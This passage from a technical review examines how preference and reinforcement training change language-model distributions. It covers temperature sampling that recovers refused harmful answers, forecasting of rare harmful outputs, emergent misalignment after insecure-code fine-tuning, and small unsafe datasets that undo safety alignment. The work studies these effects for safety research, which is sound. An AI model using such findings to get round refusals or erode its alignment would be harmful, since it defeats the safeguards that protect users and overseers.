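| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 14.5% |
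| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 15.6% |

Not all of these answers were harmful, because the models had also refused some harmless requests. On prompts that a model answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, only 0.7% to 1.4% of samples at T = 2 were harmful.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often the decision to refuse depends on chance. Four chat models answered 876 harmful requests, with five random seeds at each temperature and no truncation. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A prompt counts as a flip if its five responses did not all get the same label:

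| Model | Flips at T = 0 | Flips at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |

Greedy decoding should produce no flips. Larsen attributes those at T = 0 to small rounding differences in GPU arithmetic and to inconsistent judging. At least 9 of the 81 flips for Qwen 2.5 occurred only because the judge gave different labels to identical responses. More flips did not mean more compliance. The share of fully compliant responses was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0%, though this may be because the text was less coherent.

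### Suppressed behaviour or close calls?

Both studies tested only post-trained models, so their results don't show that a higher temperature brings back the base model's behaviour. A direct test would give the same prompts to the base, reference and chat models, with the same temperature and truncation, and check whether the chat model's non-refusals resemble the other two models' answers.

Part of the effect probably comes from prompts that the model usually refuses but sometimes answers. Suppose the first token determines whether the model refuses, and the model refuses a prompt 90% of the time at T = 1. Greedy decoding always gives a refusal, but ten samples at T = 1 will include at least one compliant answer 65% of the time. If the model complied only 0.1% of the time at T = 1, ten samples would include a compliant answer about 1% of the time at T = 1 and 27% of the time at T = 2. In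 Howard and colleagues' results, the non-refusal rate at T = 1 was between a fifth and two thirds of the rate at T = 2. Many of the non-refusals therefore seem to come from prompts that the model already had an appreciable chance of not refusing at T = 1.

The requests that flip most also tend to be ambiguous. Larsen counts a prompt as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses, pooled across temperatures, get the same label. Of the 112 requests involving copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm.

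Howard and colleagues' truncation settings also kept their experiment from testing the deep tail of the distribution. Six of the seven models sampled only from their 20 or 64 most probable tokens at each step, so the higher temperature mostly raised the probability of tokens that were already fairly plausible.

Refusal also does not seem to depend on a single memorised opening. Qwen2.5-7B began 87 of its 91 greedy refusals of harmful JailbreakBench prompts with "I'm sorry, but I". At T = 2, 43% of its samples on refused prompts departed from the greedy opening within four tokens. But about 93% of its samples on that benchmark were still refusals, so most of the responses that began differently must have refused in other words. Howard and colleagues could also use a model's internal activations at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything, to predict almost perfectly whether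 it would refuse.

### Does preference training act like a lower temperature?

If preference training only sharpened the reference model's distribution, sampling at a suitably higher temperature would undo it. The optimum of the RLHF objective is a tilted distribution, which generally differs from a sharpened reference model because it favours responses with higher rewards rather than those that were already likely. It also leaves the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded responses unchanged.

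The four-response example shows the difference. In this table, temperature acts on whole responses, as though each were a single token:

| Response | Reward | Reference | Reference at T = 0.25 | RLHF optimum, β = 0.1 | RLHF optimum at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.50 | 0.606 | 0.904 | 0.717 |
| B | 1 | 0.05 | 0.00006 | 0.090 | 0.227 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.449 | 0.394 | 0.0055 | 0.056 |
| D | 0 | 0.001 | 9.7 × 10⁻¹² | 8.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0002 |

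Sharpening almost eliminates B, which is good but uncommon, and keeps C, which is mediocre but common. Reward training does the opposite. Raising the temperature of the trained policy makes D more common again, but it also makes B more than four times as common as in the reference model. No temperature can restore the original distribution because training has moved B above C, and temperature never changes the order of the options, as *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) explains.

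The two distributions match only if the reward rises in proportion to the reference model's log-probability. A reward model that favours typical text would nearly meet this condition. Training that stops short of the optimum can also resemble sharpening, because on-policy updates tend to favour the more common of two equally good answers.

### Can one temperature restore calibration?

Calibration can test the sharpening idea. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a 70% probability are correct 70% of the time. Base models usually come close to this on multiple-choice questions, and preference training tends to make them overconfident. If training acted like a lower temperature, the same temperature correction would fix the overconfidence on every task.

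The earliest evidence comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), in which Kadavath and colleagues found that an RLHF model looked badly calibrated, but that sampling it at T = 2.5 largely fixed this on several tests. If that correction exactly reversed the training, training had raised the original probabilities to the power 2.5, which turns 60:40 into 73:27 and 90:10 into 99.6:0.4. Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might cause distortions that no temperature could repair. OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) also described a loss of calibration after RLHF.

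Later tests found that a single temperature helps but leaves a substantial error. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, fitted one temperature per model on questions from three multiple-choice datasets. They then tested it on new questions from those datasets and on a fourth dataset, ARC-Challenge. The figures show the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, for three models trained with DPO:

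| Model | Same datasets, before | Same datasets, after | ARC-Challenge, before | ARC-Challenge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 19.5 | 11.3 | 12.1 | 6.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15.6 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.1 | 8.0 | 13.2 | 9.9 |

The correction for OLMo-2 removed 57% of the error on the original datasets but only about 12% on ARC-Challenge, so the right temperature depends on the task. Fine-tuning on the same questions cut the Llama model's error to 2.4 points, which suggests that temperature scaling left much of the correctable error in place. The paper also lists Vicuna-7B, which had an error of 14.2 points, as an RLHF model, but Vicuna had only supervised fine-tuning, so preference training isn't the only possible cause of overconfidence.

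*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) compares the predictions of a pretrained model and its post-trained version. Choosing a temperature to match the post-trained model's confidence to the pretrained model's often made the post-trained model underconfident. This happened because the two models preferred different answers on some questions. Temperature can't change which answer is most likely, so on those questions the fit can only flatten the distribution. Sharpening alone could not have produced these disagreements, because it also leaves the most likely answer unchanged.

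Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, used a more flexible correction that predicts a separate temperature for each token. It improved the calibration of RLHF models by 10% to 50% over earlier methods, which suggests that the amount of sharpening varies with context. Changing the temperature also does not correct preferences about style. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that models still preferred confident wording to hedged wording at the highest temperatures it tried. A reward model in the same study scored hedged wording well below confident wording, so preference training may have reversed their order or widened the gap between them.

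Multiple-choice tests measure the probability of a single letter. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested calibration on free-form answers by drawing 50 responses per question and grouping them by meaning. The share of responses in the largest group served as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and chat models were often overconfident. In the clearest comparison, between three versions of Mistral-7B, the DPO version was much worse calibrated than the base and supervised versions, which points to preference training as the cause in that model.

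Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to the loss function. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning penalise a model for giving an answer too much or too little probability, whereas preference training does not push the model to match the frequency of correct answers. But base models lost their calibration on mathematics when they reasoned step by step. On school-level problems, the most common final answer was almost always correct but often appeared in only a modest share of samples. In that setting, sharpening the distribution over final answers would improve both accuracy and calibration.

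### Sharpening a base model instead of training it

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) asked how much of RLVR's benefit comes from sharpening alone. They sampled from the *power distribution*, in which the probability of each whole response is proportional to its base-model probability raised to a power α.

The power distribution sharpens the probabilities of whole responses, while ordinary low-temperature sampling sharpens one token at a time. Suppose one opening token leads to one response with a weight of 40, and another leads to two responses with a weight of 25 each. Low-temperature sampling at T = 0.5 squares the total weight of each opening (40² against 50²) and chooses the second opening 61% of the time. With α = 2, the power distribution squares the weight of each response before adding them (40² against 25² + 25²) and chooses the first opening 56% of the time. It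 favours openings that lead to a few very likely responses over those that lead to many less likely ones.

Raising the temperature in token-by-token sampling can even make responses less varied. Mattei and Loureiro describe a model that writes two tokens, where the first is almost a coin flip. The second is also nearly a coin flip if the first was the slightly more likely token, but it is nearly certain otherwise. Raising T from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the model choose the less likely first token more often, and the entropy of the whole response falls from 1.077 to 1.053 nats. The effect is small here, and nobody has shown how often it occurs in real language models.

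Computing the power distribution exactly would require a sum over all possible responses, so Karan and Du approximated it as follows:

1. Write a block of 192 tokens at low temperature.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
3. Accept or reject the new version at random, with better odds if the base model finds it more probable. The odds include a correction for how easily the sampler produces each version.
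4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to ten times, then add the next block.

The method needs no training and no reward, but it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Karan and Du used α = 4 and compared the results with GRPO training on mathematics problems. MATH500 contains competition problems, and HumanEval contains programming tasks that were not part of the training. The table shows the percentage solved with one response per problem:

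| Method | MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, T = 1 | 49.6 | 49.8 | 32.9 | 32.9 |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0 | 62.8 | 51.2 | 52.4 |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8 | 70.6 | 57.3 | 62.2 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 74.0 | 53.7 | 56.1 |

On MATH500, power sampling achieved about 87% of GRPO's gain for both models, and low temperature alone achieved more than half. Most of the improvement in single answers could therefore be achieved without knowing which answers were correct.

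The two methods had similar accuracy but produced different distributions. GRPO's responses were more tightly concentrated among the base model's most likely responses. Its pass@k levelled off as k grew, while power sampling's kept improving and matched the base model's at large k. GRPO therefore narrowed the output more than sharpening with α = 4 did.

These findings are about RLVR, and Karan and Du did not compare power sampling with a model trained on human preferences. Sharpening works well in mathematics because a base model's most probable responses are also more often correct. That link is weaker in open-ended conversation, where the most probable response can be empty, as Yoshida and colleagues found. With a large enough α, power sampling would return that empty response almost every time, whereas training with a reward model that scored it badly would make it rarer.

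## Whether the low-probability region still behaves like the pretrained model

Raising the temperature makes both suppressed behaviour and noise more common, so it gives little information about the deep tail. Other evidence does bear on the tail, but the claim that it still behaves like the pretrained model can mean that unwanted responses remain possible, that their probabilities relative to one another match the pretrained model's, or that a little further training can easily bring them back. Each can be true without the others. For example, fine-tuning could lower the probability of every unwanted response to 10⁻³⁰ and change the ratios between them, yet a few hundred training examples could still restore the earlier behaviour.

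### How much probability remains

Unwanted responses remain possible in every language model because the softmax never outputs an exact zero, but their probability determines whether users are likely to see them. A popular chatbot will produce a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴ every day, but will practically never produce one with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this size with the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to one fixed query shows a given behaviour. It adds up the probabilities of all responses that show the behaviour, and it can be well above zero even if every response so far was a refusal. Before a release, developers test perhaps a few thousand queries, while the deployed model may answer billions. Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation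 probabilities, so Jones and colleagues forecast how the highest value grows with the number of queries:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least as high.
3. Extend the line to a share of 1/n and convert the score back to a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

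The straight line comes from extreme-value theory. For many kinds of distribution, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three standard forms. One is the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is a straight line on this scale. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores are of the Gumbel type.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁹ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁶. On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the exponent by 1.5. The worst query's forecast elicitation probability is then 10⁻⁴ among 10,000 queries and about 0.2% among 100,000. A test that sampled one response to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found nothing.

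Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 chemical and biological hazards. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. To save computation, they mostly calculated the probability of one specified harmful answer, or of a key word within it, instead of sampling responses. Their method fits a line to the ten highest scores, while the comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table shows the average error in orders of magnitude.

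| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among n queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance that at least one of n responses is the specified answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

When Jones and colleagues extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value. But when they extrapolated from 1,000 queries to 90,000, the average error was 1.2 orders of magnitude. If both figures describe similar forecasts, the other 14% must be off by an average of at least 2.4 orders. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and the straight-line fit underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell-curve fit.

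The published errors combine results from the Claude models and their base versions, so they don't show how safety training changed the tail. Fitting the two groups separately would show whether training made all queries less risky or left a few almost as risky as before.

In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any response that contained the key word. The forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. All of these forecasts depend on deployment queries coming from the same source as the test queries, which won't be the case if users adapt their queries to what worked before. The researchers also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while going from a thousand queries to a billion would require six.

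A behaviour's elicitation probability depends on the query, so a behaviour that almost never follows one prompt may be the usual response to another. In *Learned but Not Expressed*, Shigemura (2026) asked three commercial chat models for stories and practical advice, then checked whether the responses solved problems through supernatural help or unexplained coincidence. None of the 300 responses did. When Shigemura asked directly for examples of such solutions, the models gave them in 80% to 87% of trials. This is weak evidence about training, because one person labelled all the responses and the study didn't include a base model, which might also rarely produce such solutions for the original prompts. But it illustrates that changing the prompt can move a response from the tail to the bulk without changing the model's weights.

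### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Some behaviours are too rare to appear in even 100,000 queries. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simplified version of this problem. They drew random inputs from a known distribution and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction. They chose tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. To find the true rates, they ran small models on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 model calls, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these events even once.

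*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the event more common, then corrects for the change. If the event has a probability of 10⁻⁷ under the original distribution and 10% under the new one, each success gets a weight of about one millionth. The method works only if it finds inputs that trigger the event. RePULSe, the training method that searches for bad outputs, uses the same kind of reweighting.

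*Activation extrapolation* avoids the search. Wu and Hilton tested two versions. The better one records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and splits each one into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently, which is only approximately true.

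Importance sampling gave the best estimates, and the better extrapolation method also beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still see a use for extrapolation when it is infeasible to search for an input that produces a given output. For example, it is practically impossible to find an input that gives a particular output of a cryptographic hash function, but it is easy to estimate the probability of that output if one treats the function as random.

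Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found a problem in how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the penalty was p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. This is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate, 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate, and infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling often gives for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite penalties by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu propose a penalty that stays finite at zero and lets users choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

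A new estimator reaches a rare event in stages. For example, it might split an event with a probability of 10⁻⁸ into eight steps of 10% each. At each step, it keeps the activations closest to producing the target token, copies them and varies the copies slightly. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, it beat the strongest earlier method on one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on a two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized heavily, Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Extrapolation might therefore suit someone checking for catastrophic failures, unless they also want to avoid false alarms.

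All of these results come from models with one to four layers and from single-token behaviours. The models always choose their top token, so the randomness comes from the inputs. For preference training, the probability of a kind of response to a fixed prompt is more relevant. Researchers can calculate the probability of any one string directly, but adding up the probabilities of all the strings that count as a dangerous answer remains difficult. Neither paper compares a fine-tuned model with the model it came from.

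### Whether the odds among unlikely responses survive

By the ratio rule, the RLHF optimum keeps the odds between equally rewarded responses unchanged. In logarithms, the tilted distribution is

log π*(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

Perfect training would therefore shift the log-probabilities of all equally rewarded responses by the same amount.

The squeezing effect, in which pushing down an unlikely response also lowers most others, does little to the odds within the deep tail in the simple model with a separate score for each response. Responses there have almost no probability, so they all lose about the same amount of log-probability, and the odds change mainly between the tail and the bulk of the distribution. Squeezing does distort the tail when it acts on individual tokens. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of each unlikely token in a response from −8 to −9, while the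 likely tokens contribute almost nothing to the total. A response with five unlikely tokens falls from −40 to −45, and one with ten falls from −80 to −90, so the odds between them grow by a factor of e⁵, or about 150.

Several experiments have measured the probability of fixed texts before and after training. In Plyusov and colleagues' RLVR runs, rare correct solutions became much less likely, and in Mouiche and Bahi's DPO experiment, unrelated texts lost more probability than preferred responses did. Both results show that training changes the odds between broad groups of responses, but they are averages, so we can't tell from them what happened to the odds within each group.

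Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, scored nine collections of texts under three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. One was the base model. Another was the instruct model, which Giordani describes as aligned by supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison does not isolate preference training. The last was an instruct model with further training on code that contained security flaws. The table shows average log-probabilities for six of the collections, with 400 texts in each:

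| Texts | Base | Instruct | After insecure-code training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions and answers (Alpaca) | −95.3 | −123.9 | −81.9 |
| Truthful answers (TruthfulQA) | −43.1 | −77.5 | −33.9 |
| Insecure code | −49.7 | −105.4 | −18.3 |
| Toxic answers | −171.2 | −235.3 | −164.7 |
| Implicitly toxic answers | −115.2 | −187.1 | −100.9 |
| Toxic questions and answers | −626.8 | −711.7 | −635.6 |

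The instruct model gives every collection of texts less probability than the base model does. Log-probability fell by between 30% and 80% of the base model's value for harmless texts and between 14% and 112% for harmful ones, and Giordani found no significant difference between the two groups. If instruction tuning had mainly suppressed harmful content, the drop should have been much smaller for harmless texts. A simpler explanation is that the instruct model has a strong style of its own and gives less probability to text in any other style.

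A regression on individual responses could test directly whether the odds survive:

1. Fix a prompt and collect several hundred unlikely responses of equal length, for example by writing them, taking them from other models or sampling the reference model at a high temperature.
2. Compute the log-probability of each response under the reference model and under the trained model, and its score from the reward model.
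3. Regress the trained log-probability on the reference log-probability and the reward.

If training reached the tilted distribution, the slope on the reference log-probability would be 1, the coefficient on the reward would be 1/β, and the points would lie almost exactly on the fitted plane. Token-level squeezing would give a slope above 1, such as the 45/40, or 1.125, in the example with five and ten unlikely tokens. A slope below 1 would mean that training had brought the probabilities of the unlikely responses closer together.

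The controls matter because length alone can make the points fall close to a line. A line through the nine collection averages in Giordani's data has a slope of about 1.13, but long texts have low probabilities under any model, so this slope probably reflects length more than training. Leaving out the reward could also distort the slope. If the reward rises by 0.02 for each unit of reference log-probability, a perfect RLHF policy at β = 0.1 would have a slope of 1.2. Researchers would also need to choose the responses without looking at the trained model's probabilities, since selecting responses with low probability under that model would bias the slope.

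Even a slope of exactly 1 would not by itself show that fine-tuning preserved the relative probabilities of unlikely responses. If responses typically lay five units of log-probability from the fitted line, the odds between the two responses in many pairs would have changed by a factor of a hundred or more, and only the average relationship would have remained the same.

### Whether further training brings the old behaviour back

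Giordani's third model comes from work on *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a chat model on insecure code made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Giordani argues that the narrow training eroded the earlier alignment, and that the harmful answers were the base model's behaviour returning.

The token probabilities partly support this. Giordani computed the token-by-token probability of a harmful answer to a question about the model's wishes. The base model and the insecure-code model gave the answer similar probabilities, while the instruct model gave it a much lower one. On a larger scale, the last column of the table shows that insecure-code training made every collection more likely than under the instruct model and brought the toxic collections close to their base-model values.

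Giordani also measured how far each model's internal activations lay along an "alignment direction", defined as the average difference between the instruct and base models' activations. The insecure-code model's activations stayed close to the instruct model's in the early layers and moved back towards the base model's from about layer 30.

However, the probabilities of harmless texts rose as well. In eight of the nine collections, the insecure-code model gave the texts a higher probability than even the base model did, so it did not simply revert to the base model. Its uncertainty, measured as the average entropy of its next-token predictions, moved only 25% to 44% of the way from the instruct model's value back to the base model's, depending on the collection.

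The insecure-code training may therefore have weakened the instruct model's characteristic style, making all other styles more likely, harmful or not. Giordani's comparison doesn't include a model trained on ordinary, secure code. If training on secure code raised the probability of toxic texts by as much, this weakening of style would explain the table's results, but it would not explain why insecure code in particular leads to harmful answers.

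Alternatively, the training may have taught the model something harmful. Giordani compared two datasets with identical code, one of which presented the security flaws as intentional and educational. The two versions pushed the instruct model's weights in different and sometimes opposite directions, and Betley and colleagues had found that the educational version did not cause misalignment. Giordani also found that one of the main directions separating the instruct and base models' activations on insecure code closely matched the main direction separating them on toxic text. These results are consistent with the erosion of a shared safety mechanism, but also with the model learning from the insecure code to act with bad intent. Giordani acknowledges that the gradient evidence does not prove a cause.

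### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024; not the group that proposed EXO) offer a general theory of why alignment might be easy to undo. They call a model's tendency to return to its pretrained distribution *elasticity*. It combines *resistance*, which makes a pretrained model hard to change, with *rebound*, which makes a more heavily aligned model return faster.

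The theory treats a language model as a compression program. A text with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so a model that predicts a dataset well also compresses it well. Ji and colleagues consider a model that compresses a large pretraining dataset, a small alignment dataset and an even smaller set of new data. They prove that if the pretraining data are k times as large as the alignment data, adding new data worsens the fit to the alignment data roughly k times as fast as it worsens the fit to the pretraining data. They compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end, with the larger dataset as the stiffer spring, which stretches less when the pair is pulled.

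The theorem assumes that the model trains on all three datasets together. In practice, fine-tuning follows pretraining and usually doesn't include the pretraining text, so recent examples have far more influence than their share of the data. If only that share mattered, a few thousand safe answers could hardly have changed a model trained on trillions of tokens. The proof also assumes that the probabilities in each dataset follow a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as their main theoretical limitation.

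To test for resistance, the researchers fine-tuned Llama models on ordinary supervised data and saved three checkpoints. They then trained later checkpoints on the outputs of earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on the outputs of later ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier outputs gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap ranged from large (0.227 against 0.323) to negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). The two directions used different target texts, so the lower loss may only mean that the earlier checkpoints' outputs were easier to predict.

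The rebound experiments trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models trained on more positive reviews or safe answers began the second stage with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The drop was steep at first and then levelled off. It was steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

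This is good evidence that a little opposing data can quickly undo supervised fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence of a return to the pretrained model, because the second round of training directly targeted the opposite behaviour. The experiments measured sentiment and safety, so a model that had moved past the pretrained distribution to something worse could have produced the same scores. Larger models may also learn faster from any data. A better test of elasticity would be to train on unrelated, neutral text and then compare the model's token probabilities with the pretrained model's.

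Large gradients could explain part of the rebound without any pull from the pretraining data. If a model assigns very low probability to unsafe text, its loss on that text is high, so training on it produces larger updates. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adopts the elasticity theory but links reversion to these high-gradient examples, where the aligned model's predictions differ most from the new data. Large gradients would explain a fast initial fall, but not why the models with the most positive training ended up lowest.

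### Useful responses that training lost

If fine-tuning left unlikely responses as they were, a trained model should still find the unusual correct answers that the earlier model found, given enough attempts. RLVR allows a direct test. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, and starting models with trained ones on code and visual reasoning. The trained models were ahead at pass@1, but the models they started from usually caught up and overtook them as k grew. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 mathematics problems using GRPO without a KL penalty:

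| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a set of coding problems, the trained model failed on four that its starting model had solved and solved one that its starting model had not. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave the trained model's solutions relatively high probabilities, so the training had mostly made already likely solutions more common.

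The base model sometimes scores lower than the trained models. On MATH500, models trained with six different algorithms all scored 0.2 to 1.2 points higher than it at pass@256. Three of the six also scored slightly higher on the new problems in the table's experiment.

The sampling settings may account for some of the loss. Yue and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a nucleus threshold of 0.95. Suppose training changes the odds between two tokens from 80:20 to 90:10. At that temperature, the odds become about 91:9 before training and 97.5:2.5 after. Nucleus sampling then keeps both tokens before training but only the more likely one after, so any solution that needs the other token never appears in the samples. This sharpening does not explain the whole loss, because when Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its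 pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

Later studies agree that training loses some correct solutions but disagree about how widespread the loss is. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that more questions lost a correct solution than gained one. In some models, uncertainty about the next token rose while the final answers became less varied. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) reports that the trained model did better on the average problem at almost every level of difficulty. The loss when many answers were sampled per problem (large k) came from the 2% to 3% of solvable problems on which the trained model kept repeating the same wrong answer.

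A small minority of problems can reverse the ranking because pass@k at large k depends mainly on the problems a model almost never solves. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 2% of the time. After training, it solves 97 of them 30% of the time and never solves the other three. Pass@1 rises from 2% to 29%, but pass@256 falls from 99.4% to 97%. In the paper's controlled runs on 3,000 new problems, the GRPO model fell behind the base model at about k = 200, while the supervised fine-tuned model stayed ahead of it up to the limit of k = 4,096.

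Training can also add solutions. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, though losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. The base model would probably solve some of the newly solvable problems in a fresh set of samples, because a model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt fails 256 times in a row 77% of the time. The paper's conclusion that the base model could not solve them at all is therefore too strong.

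Longer or better-guided training may change how the trained and pretrained models compare. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that every gain at pass@1 comes with a loss at larger k, but it also cites work by Liu and colleagues in which prolonged reinforcement learning kept the trained model ahead of the pretrained one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the model limited help from a teacher on problems at the edge of its ability, so that some attempts succeed and provide a training signal. This raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary RLVR.

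These results cover only the more probable part of the tail. A model needs a success rate of about 0.27% to have an even chance of solving a problem in 256 attempts, and that rate is the combined probability of all correct solutions. Pass@256 therefore measures outcomes that occur roughly once in several hundred samples. The losses show that training can change the probabilities of such outcomes very unevenly, but they don't measure responses with probabilities of 10⁻⁹ or below. A checker's rewards may also affect unusual proofs differently from how a preference model's scores affect unusual opinions or dangerous instructions.
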